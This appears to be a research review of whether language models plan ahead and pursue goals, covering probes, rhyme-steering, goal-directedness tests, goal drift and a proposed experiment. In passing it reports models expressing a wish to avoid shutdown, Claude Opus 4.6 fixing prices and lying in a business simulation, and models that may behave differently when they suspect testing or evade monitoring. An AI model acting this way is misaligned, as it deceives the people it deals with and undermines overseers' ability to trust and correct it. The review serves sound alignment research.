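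The tuned models' answers to a prompt passed through several anchor spans, or shared sequences of text, in the same order, with varied text in between. On average, the most common ten-token sequence appeared in 60% of a tuned model's answers to a prompt, almost twice the share for the base model. A quarter of the answers shared a sequence of 25 tokens, about a sentence. The overlap was greatest near the beginning and the end, so answers that diverged in the middle tended to converge again. In the examples the researchers diagrammed, the base model's answers had no such shared structure. The researchers call this structure an implicit blueprint and suggest that it helps the model plan ahead.

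A general lack of variety in the tuned models' text cannot explain the anchor spans. The researchers tested this by adjusting nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most likely tokens that together make up a share p of the probability. Using p = 0.7 for the base models and p = 0.9 for the tuned ones made their overall variety similar. For the 70-billion-parameter models, 49% of four-token sequences were distinct in the base model's answers and 44% in the tuned model's. For the 7-billion-parameter models, the figures were 40% and 45%. The anchor spans were still there, so the tuned models differ from the base models in where their text varies, and they are not just base models that avoid unlikely words.

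The comparison does not rule out a memorised template as an explanation. Thank-you letters written from one form share an opening and a closing but differ in the middle, where the sender names the gift. The sender can write the opening without thinking about the closing. Fine-tuning on answers with a common layout could similarly train a model to reproduce that layout without planning the ending in advance.

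A fair test would forbid one of the later anchor spans and tell the model so at the start. The earlier text should change if it had been preparing for that span, but should stay the same until the span is due if the model was following a fixed template. Li and colleagues observed only finished answers, so their experiment cannot distinguish between these cases.

### Future words in the network's activity

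Li and colleagues used linear probes to study one pair of models, the base and tuned versions of the smaller Llama 2. A probe is a simple statistical model trained to read some fact from a network's internal activity. The researchers trained the probes on a late layer to predict tokens up to three places beyond the next one. The probes predicted the tuned model's own text more accurately than the base model's.

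Predicting a tuned model's later tokens from its activity may not show that it plans ahead, because its text seems to be easier to predict whichever model reads it. When the texts were swapped, the base model's activity predicted the tuned model's later tokens better than the tuned model's activity predicted the base model's. The base model had not written the tuned model's text, so it could not have had a plan for it.

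Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give a more extreme example. If a model only ever repeats one token, or counts 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could predict its output any distance ahead, although neither task requires planning. They also rechecked a kind of result that earlier researchers had counted as planning. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked them to continue it by introducing an animal. Before some of the models had written a word, a probe could often predict which of four common animals they would introduce. Hanna and Ameisen then replaced the model's activity at the end of the prompt with activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal. That animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases in every model they tried, so what the probe detected mostly did not determine which animal the model introduced.

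Activity that affects later words may not have been learned for that purpose. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two ways such activity can arise. In pre-caching, the network learns to compute something now because it will help with later tokens, even if it is useless for the next one. With breadcrumbs, the network computes something for the next token that also happens to be useful later.

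Ordinary training allows pre-caching, in which a language model computes something at one position that only helps it predict later tokens. Later positions can draw on what the model computed earlier, so an error on a late token can adjust the computation at an early one. Wu and colleagues blocked this training signal, a method they call myopic training, and measured how much worse the resulting models predicted. On an artificial number task that rewards advance computation, the myopic models did little better than always answering zero, while ordinary models had almost no error. On English text, the difference was small for a model the size of GPT-2, which suggests breadcrumbs, meaning that the computation that helps predict the next token also happens to help with later ones. The difference grew in larger models.

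Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found that myopic training did more harm to tiny models trained on children's stories. It raised their average loss from 2.53 to 3.29, though they still learned simple syntax about as well. Pre-caching evidently matters for telling a coherent story. In Gemma 2, an open model from Google, however, the features most useful for predicting several tokens ahead tended to be ones that mainly helped predict the next token, so much of the apparent foresight found with probes may be breadcrumbs.

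The small models in both studies learned only to predict text. A network can compute things in advance on purpose, in the sense that training selected the computation for its later use, even if no one rewarded the network for an outcome.

### Changing the rhyme

Better evidence of planning comes from changing a network's activity and seeing how its output changes. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They split its activity into features, patterns that usually correspond to a recognisable concept. They gave the model the first line of a couplet, in which a man sees a carrot and has to grab it. The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit."

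Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line, so it was not improvising the line and looking for a rhyme only at the end. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like", by way of features for comparisons. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit".

They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. It usually made the word fit. In a poem about boxes of books, for example, it wrote about stories that make pages "hop and bounce like a rabbit". In the carrot poem, inserting the "green" feature had an effect only at the line-break token.

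Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, and they describe their cases as existence proofs. Their tools give a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they try. Still, their result meets the demanding standard in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), which counts a model as planning for a later word only if a feature represents that word and suppressing the feature changes the words in between. Nobody has shown that models plan for anchor spans in this sense.

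Claude 3.5 Haiku had been through fine-tuning, so the experiment cannot show whether fine-tuning produced the planning.

### Planning in base models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models in *What's the plan?*, with base and tuned versions of nearly all of them. They averaged a model's activity over many first lines that ended in one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and added the difference to the activity at the end of a new first line. This usually switched the rhyme of the next line and also changed the words leading up to it. Without steering, one version of Gemma 2 wrote a line that began "Soaring above" and ended with joy that will "sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote a line that began the same way but ended with everything bathed in a golden "light".

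A model could change its wording without making the rhyme more likely. To check, Maar and colleagues removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second line, then had the model supply the missing word. Even with no sign left that the text was a rhyme, every model chose a word from the right rhyme family more often than chance, so the remaining words did make a rhyming ending more likely. This was true even of base models with as few as a billion parameters. Instruction-tuned models scored higher, but they were also better at rhyming in general.

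Hanna and Ameisen studied how models choose between "a" and "an". To describe someone who handles financial records as "an accountant", a model has to write "an" before the noun. Qwen3 models with up to 1.7 billion parameters always wrote "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. Suppressing the 14-billion-parameter model's features for the coming noun made "an" less likely. Base models were slightly better at this task than fine-tuned models, but much worse at choosing between "is" and "are" before the answer to a subtraction. Base models already have the ability to plan, and fine-tuning seems to improve it on tasks that the training gives them practice at.

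For couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning than Maar and colleagues did. They could switch the rhyme in larger Qwen3 models, but the rewritten lines were no better at leading to the new rhyme than the original lines. The difference may come from the tests. Hanna and Ameisen kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme while it generated the last word, which could have hidden a modest contribution from the wording.

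Models also differ in where they store the rhyme. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested fourteen open models of different sizes. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read the coming rhyme from activity at the line break. But replacing that activity changed the rhyme in only one model, Gemma 3 27B, which switched up to 63% of the time. The others continued to rely on the last word of the first line. The probe results alone would have wrongly suggested that several models were using a plan stored at the line break.

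These findings don't suggest that models normally plan a whole answer in advance. On ordinary text, Ma and Rui's probes predicted the token eight positions ahead no better than a guess based on token frequency. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that small models planned only a few tokens ahead in text governed by local grammar, and further ahead when they had to find a path through a network. An anchor span at the end of a long answer is hundreds of tokens from the start, much further ahead than any planning found in these experiments.

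### Whose end the plan serves

The rhyme experiments show a model choosing means to an end. Changing the planned word changes the words that lead to it, which neither a lower sampling temperature nor a fixed form would explain. But the end is a word in the text, and predicting text well also requires representing such ends.

Suppose 70% of writers would follow the sentence about financial records with "accountant" and 30% with "bookkeeper". The right probability for "an" is then 70%, and a model can only arrive at it by considering which noun will follow. Similarly, poets often choose a rhyme before they write the line, so a model that predicts poems has to anticipate the rhyme, or it will assign too little probability to the words that prepare for it. Base models plan because the people who wrote their training text planned, just as they write scheming characters because those people wrote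 them.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning may put more pressure on a model to plan, because the model trains on its own outputs and poor planning affects what it has to continue from. When a base model in training wrongly expects "a", the next token it sees is still "an", because the text already exists, so it never has to continue from its own mistake. The argument about relying on one's own next words is therefore strongest for models trained with reinforcement learning. Testing it would require comparing the same model before and after reinforcement learning, on tasks that it does equally well at both stages.

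One of Hanna and Ameisen's checks hints at how firmly models keep to a planned word. The models read that there were some animals and that some of them left, then had to say how many remained. The researchers supplied the wrong verb, for example "is" when several animals remained. The smaller models still gave the correct number, even when this produced "there are 1 dog". The two largest, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, often changed the number to suit the verb, tending to answer 1 after "is".

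A writer trying to report the right number would have kept it after "is", either accepting the bad grammar or rephrasing, as in "is a group of three". For a predictor, "is" is evidence that the number will be one, so it makes sense to revise the forecast. Without the inserted word, the 14-billion-parameter model produced verbs that agreed with the number, so it had presumably computed the number beforehand, yet it changed the number when someone else supplied the verb.

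## Tests of goal pursuit in language models

Researchers can also look for goals without measuring how varied a model's output is. They can ask the model what goals it has, or give it a goal and observe what it does to achieve it.

### Asking a model what it wants

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, listed possible markers of agentic behaviour. Some are aims that would serve almost any goal, such as staying switched on. A researcher might ask a model what it would do if people wanted to shut it down, whether it wants money, or how it would react to a plan to change its goal. Others concern how far ahead a model looks. To test this, a researcher might tell a helpful assistant that one unhelpful answer now will let it help many more people later. If the assistant's goal is to give as much help as possible in total, it should give the unhelpful answer.

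Researchers can use the markers to test the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, which Hubinger and colleagues consider plausible but uncertain. A prompt conditions a predictor by giving it information about the text it has to continue. According to the hypothesis, RLHF does the same thing by changing the network's weights, so the resulting model is still a predictor, but it predicts the kind of text that raters like. If the hypothesis is false, RLHF may produce an agent that chooses its words for their effects.

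It could fail because a base model already contains much of what an agent needs. To predict people, it has to represent how they pursue goals. RLHF might first make the model predict a very helpful character, then strip away everything except the machinery that this character uses to choose actions. The network would then use that machinery to choose its own output. Training could also lead to the same result if it favours simplicity, because a full description of the right helpful character may be more complicated than a simple goal combined with the ability to work out what raters reward.

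Hubinger and colleagues treat mode collapse as a mild warning sign. In theory, RLHF with a KL penalty should keep equally good answers in their original proportions, so a model that has lost some of them has departed from the theory and may have done so in more worrying ways too. But they also explain how approval training could cause collapse in a system without goals. Suppose people answer a question with A half the time and B half the time, and a model always answers A. The pre-training loss depends on KL(people‖model), which is infinite here because the model gives B no probability. Training on human approval is closer to minimising KL(model‖people), which is only one bit. It therefore penalises a model much less for omitting answers people would give than for giving answers they would not.

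Comparing the markers before and after RLHF would not distinguish a model that pursues goals from a predictor, because a predictor also shows more of them when it has to predict a more agent-like character. The researchers therefore suggest comparing models with people. A model that scored much higher than people would probably not be predicting a person, although it could still be predicting a ruthless character.

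*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer et al., 2022) reported the first results of this kind, using large sets of test questions written by language models. Larger models more often expressed a desire to acquire resources and preserve their goals, and models with more RLHF more often expressed a desire to avoid being shut down.

Readers of both papers objected that a predictor can say such things without being an agent. Many characters would write "I want money", and writing it doesn't bring the model any money. Better evidence of agency would be a model that departed from good prediction in ways that kept steering towards some result. The researchers largely agreed. They replied that the markers mostly don't test whether a model is a predictor, but that if it is one, the markers show how agentic the thing it predicts is. This also worried them,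 since a predictor that plays a dangerous agent well enough may be dangerous.

An example from Marks and colleagues supports the objection. They wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, including a line about not revealing "my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". This is a stock goal for AIs in stories about AI takeover, and the researchers find it extremely implausible that the model's training would have rewarded it.

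One marker on the list depends less on a model's self-reports. The researcher asks the model to predict which experiment a team will run next and what the result will be, and adds that the team will try to do whatever the model predicts. A system with the goal of making its predictions come true should name a simple experiment with an obvious result. If the researcher instead says that the team will ignore the prediction, the bias toward such experiments should disappear.

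### Using the abilities it has

A model can fail to reach a goal because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these. Their score is

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result with the model's abilities − random result).

For example, a model scores 0.5 if it builds a 16 cm tower when random choices would produce 15 cm on average and its abilities would allow 17 cm. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its measurements allow.

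The tasks took place in a simulated world with three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, the model had to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. If two blocks are 9.0 and 9.5 cm high, a single reading of each will put them in the wrong order 35% of the time, and averaging nine readings of each reduces this to 13%.

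Everitt and colleagues tested how well a model could measure by having it estimate one block's height in a separate task. They then simulated how high its towers would be if it made errors of the same size while building. In other tasks, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, build those towers despite random disturbances and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia, or do all of this without knowing the heights. For these tasks, they also separately tested how well it could list, compare and build arrangements.

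Most of the eight models, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and then built a suboptimal tower without taking any more.

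In another run, the same model measured each of four blocks once, then took three more readings of each of the two that seemed highest. It built the best possible tower. A fixed habit of measuring every block the same number of times would not have produced these unequal counts.

To test whether long contexts made the models worse at measuring, the researchers led the Gemini models through the steps one at a time within a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to manage the whole task, so context length was not the main cause of their poor measuring. Gemini 2.0 Flash did somewhat better when a system prompt told it to "really go for it", and worse when one told it that its answer didn't matter.

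The models ranked in a similar order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score measures something fairly stable. Each prompt supplied the goal, so the score does not show a goal that a model would pursue without instructions. The models may also have been trading the supplied goal off against habits from fine-tuning, such as finishing quickly.

Persistence is not necessarily evidence of a goal. Weaker models sometimes got stuck in loops and kept measuring, so the number of readings may not show how strongly a model pursues an accurate height. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish habit from deliberate effort by counting readings, and they reported the median to limit the effect of looping runs. Each additional reading also improves the estimate less, so a model whose goal was a good estimate would eventually stop.

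### Behaviour and beliefs in a grid world

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* compares what a model does with what its internal activity seems to represent. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid showing the walls, the model's position and a goal. The model had to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, choosing one move at a time. The grids ranged in size from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and in layout from open floors to mazes. There were ten grids of each kind, and the model attempted each grid ten times.

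As the grids got larger and fuller, the model chose fewer optimal moves, and its moves varied more between attempts. One would expect both changes from a system that is uncertain how to reach its goal. The researchers measured the variation by counting moves across attempts, because the probability of the chosen move was close to 1 by the time the model had finished reasoning. Token entropy at that point would have been near zero even where the model often chose a different move on another attempt.

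Reflecting or rotating the grid, transposing it, or swapping the start and the goal made no statistically significant difference to performance.

The researchers also added keys and doors. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 attempts. When they removed the door, the model picked up the key in only 17% of attempts. A model pursuing the goal should change its behaviour in this way, because the key was useful only for opening the door. But 75% of its remaining mistakes were moves towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them, the model picked up the key 67% of the time. The researchers suggest that it had learned from text about games that keys mean progress. The prompt's explanation of how keys work may also have drawn the model to the key. In this simple setting, the model's behaviour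 looks like a mixture of pursuing the assigned goal and following an association.

To study what the model represented, the researchers trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activity before it began to reason. A small neural network identified about 70% of squares correctly, while a linear probe identified 39% on the grids where the network did best. The reconstructions usually placed the model and the goal within about two squares of their true positions but were poor at locating walls. Accuracy fell from 75% before the model reasoned to 60% afterward.

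On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the reconstructed grid. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 58% were optimal on the reconstructed one. The researchers conclude that many failures came from the model's imprecise representation of the grid, and that its moves were still sensible given that representation.

That conclusion may be right, but the 58% supports it less strongly than it seems to. Two of the four possible moves often lead towards a goal, so a mistaken move will often fit a mistaken map by chance. The model's moves also fitted the real grid better than the reconstructed one in nearly every condition, so the probe had probably missed some of the information the model was using. The researchers got a better fit by considering several possible positions for the model and the goal, but this also makes more moves count as optimal.

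Another probe predicted the next ten moves from the model's activity. It got the next move right 41.5% of the time using activity from before the model reasoned and 66.5% using activity from afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing. It got the first five moves all right more often with the activity from before the reasoning, but still only 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would do so about 0.1% of the time, although guessing a straight path would do better than that. The model's activity seems to represent a rough route before the reasoning and mainly the next move afterwards.

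The evidence that these representations control the moves is weak. The researchers replaced the activity in a single layer with activity from a grid where the model or the goal was elsewhere, and this never changed the move in 456 trials. Replacing the activity in all the layers at once did change it, but doing this for the whole map is close to giving the model a different map.

### Keeping a goal under pressure

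A model pursuing a goal should also keep to it through distractions and a long detour. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having models manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt gave each model a goal, such as minimising the emissions of the companies in its portfolio. The model then received emails and news articles containing arguments for profit, but no instructions to change its goal. The researchers measured drift as the fall in the share of the budget invested in stocks that suited the goal. If a model invested 80% in low-emission companies without pressure and 60% with it, its drift was 0.2.

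All four models drifted when the prompt simply stated the goal. Scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the assigned goal was low emissions, and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit and the messages argued for low emissions. A more forceful prompt, which said that the assigned goal was the model's only goal, greatly reduced the drift.

In a harder test, the models had to maximise profit temporarily, as a means of strengthening the fund, then sell the high-emission stocks and return to their main goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch in 240 runs. Its one serious lapse was failing to sell the high-emission stocks after the longest period of pursuing profit, under pressure from messages. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially from the main goal after 16 rounds of pursuing profit, even without pressure. When the researchers asked the models to state their goals at the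 end, the answers generally matched their behaviour.

The researchers then looked for the cause of the drift. Filling the gap before the switch with one repeated token produced much less drift, so distance from the original instruction was not the main problem. Clearing the conversation but keeping the portfolio removed the tendency to drift more after longer detours, so a complicated portfolio was not the problem either. But when the researchers replaced the models' earlier replies with the same meaningless sentence, the models failed to resume trading more often as the number of these replies grew. The models that had drifted most in the original test tended to be the most affected, though most of these correlations were not statistically significant. Arike and colleagues call the evidence that models imitate their earlier behaviour suggestive.

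If they are right, imitation can make a model look more committed to a goal than it is. A model that buys low-emission stocks in every round, regardless of the emails it receives, could be pursuing low emissions or copying its own previous rounds, much as a repetition loop continues because of the copies already in the text. We can distinguish the two only after the switch, when the goal requires something different from the pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly passed this test, which is evidence that it wasn't only copying. All four models date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of how much current agents drift.

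The most effective messages appealed to qualities that developers train models to have. For example, an email explaining how higher profits would help pension funds worked better than a blunt demand. The models may have been weighing the assigned goal against a general aim of being helpful, though it is unclear whose aim that would be.

### The network or the character

A preference that an assistant shows could belong to the character the network portrays or to the network itself. Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities. At one end, the network has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant only as long as that serves those goals. This view is known by the image of the shoggoth, a monster from horror fiction. At the other end, the network is like an operating system or a simulation engine that runs the Assistant but has no goals of its own, so any goals belong to the character.

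In between, the network might contain a simple mechanism that chooses which character to play. For example, a model trained to keep users talking might learn to switch between characters until one holds the user's attention. The system as a whole would then pursue attention, although no character had that goal. Such a mechanism would probably be crude, and its goal would probably be easy to guess from the training.

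Marks and colleagues give two main reasons to expect most goals to belong to the character. The first is that fine-tuning may mainly bring out abilities the base model already has. The second is that a network that can already portray people pursuing goals can fit its new training by reusing that ability, which is simpler than developing a separate agent from scratch. Both reasons have limits, because networks such as AlphaZero learned to pursue victory without human text to imitate, and longer reinforcement learning gives a language model more opportunity to do something similar. But Marks and colleagues say their account did not seem to become less accurate in 2025, when developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning.

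In the researchers' coin-flip experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was writing the user's words when it predicted the result that led to a task it preferred. A strict simulator should have kept the Assistant's tastes out of the user's words. Similarly, when the model received the start of a recipe for anthrax with no chat formatting, it always changed the subject. On the shoggoth view, the network itself has taken on the preferences. On the operating system view, the Assistant's traits have leaked into other text. The model may also have learned to predict a world in which events go the way the Assistant would like. The researchers don't think the evidence clearly favours any of these explanations.

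Replacing the character, as in the Romeo example, could help show whether a preference belongs to the character or to the network. The block, grid and trading experiments did not vary the character. Their prompts assigned both the role and the goal, so success shows that the system can pursue a goal in that role, but is little evidence of what the network would pursue in another role.

### Agents at work

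The best evidence that current systems can pursue outcomes comes from long tasks. The evaluation group METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. This length has grown quickly. The tasks mostly involve software, and something usually goes wrong along the way, so a system that could only follow memorised steps would rarely finish the longer ones. The finding does not depend on how varied the agents' text is, and an agent that tries several repairs before one works may have quite high entropy.

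Cheating provides a different kind of evidence, because an agent that cheats reaches the scored result by a route its user did not intend, as someone who cares only about the score would. Marks and colleagues describe a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a business for maximum profit, and it agreed with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations to lower its costs. An agent may also cheat because it learned particular tricks that earned rewards in training. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher could make a familiar trick useless and see whether the agent finds a new one. A low rate of cheating is not a sign of weak goals, since an agent that wants to do what the user asked has a reason not to cheat.

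All these tests are harder to interpret if the model suspects it is being tested. Researchers can look for signs of suspicion in the model's written reasoning, but they may not be able to rely on this for long. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), an account of its pre-release model testing, that several of the properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening.

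A model that suspects it is being tested may not act differently because of it. But if a model suspected a test in nearly every run, few runs would be left for comparison, and those might be unusual in other ways. When a model suspects a test, good behaviour could come from a goal of behaving well or a goal of passing. Hubinger and colleagues had warned that their markers could not rule out deception for this reason, as a deceptive model could give whatever answers would keep it from being noticed. Poor behaviour is ambiguous too, because a model that thinks a scenario is fictional may treat the harm as fictional.

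If a model pursued some result only when it believed nobody was watching, and changed its behaviour whenever a researcher changed that belief, this would be much better evidence of a goal than a stock answer.

### A proposed experiment on a favourite answer

The experiment proposed below applies these ideas to a favourite answer, the sort of behaviour that started the discussion. Marks and colleagues already did part of it in their coin-flip study, but they did not block an answer, and neither "heads" nor "tails" was an established favourite.

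For example, a model might answer 7 in 80% of runs when asked for a whole number from 0 to 10. The researchers let it choose directly between pairs of tasks until they find one, A, that it reliably prefers to another, B. They then ask for a number again, but explain that a program will read the answer and assign task A next if it is 7 and task B otherwise. The prompt does not ask the model to aim for either task or suggest that the user cares which one comes next. In half the runs, the researchers reverse the rule, so that 7 leads to B.

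The result is the difference in how often the model answers 7 under the two rules. A collapsed predictor should score about 0 percentage points (80% − 80%). A model that chooses its answer to get task A could score close to 100 points (100% − 0%). A score such as 30 points (90% − 60%) would suggest a habit that consequences can partly override. With 1,000 runs under each rule and a true rate of 80% under both, chance alone would produce a difference of more than about 3.5 points only one time in twenty.

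A model might also have recording the number 7 as a goal in itself, in which case it would ignore the tasks and look just like a collapsed predictor. To distinguish the two, the researchers drop the tasks and tell the model that the program will swap 7 and 4 before saving the answer. A model with this goal should then enter 4. In another version, the program rejects the digit 7 but accepts words and sums, so the model can still achieve this goal by writing "seven" or "3 + 4".

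| Change | Collapsed predictor | Model that wants 7 on the record | Model that wants task A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 leads to A, other numbers to B | Usually 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 7 leads to B, other numbers to A | Usually 7 | 7 | Another number |
| The program swaps 7 and 4, with no tasks attached | Usually 7 | 4 | No reason to change its usual answer |
| The program rejects the digit 7, with no tasks attached | Its next most common number | "Seven", "3 + 4" or another way round | No reason to look for a way round |

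The researchers should ask the model directly to get task A, and separately to get 7 onto the record, because a model that fails when told to do these things may lack the ability. They should give the base model the same prompts to see how much of any change comes from ordinary prediction. They should count answers over many runs, since the final token's probability may be close to 1 once the model has reasoned. They could place the question inside a longer and duller job to make the model less likely to suspect a test, and compare the runs in which it mentions being tested to those in which it doesn't.

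If the answers do follow the consequences, the researchers can repeat the experiment by asking the model to write a story in which a character who prefers B has to pick the number. A model that is portraying the character should pick the number that leads to B. If it keeps picking the number that leads to A for characters with many different tastes, the preference probably does not belong to any one character.
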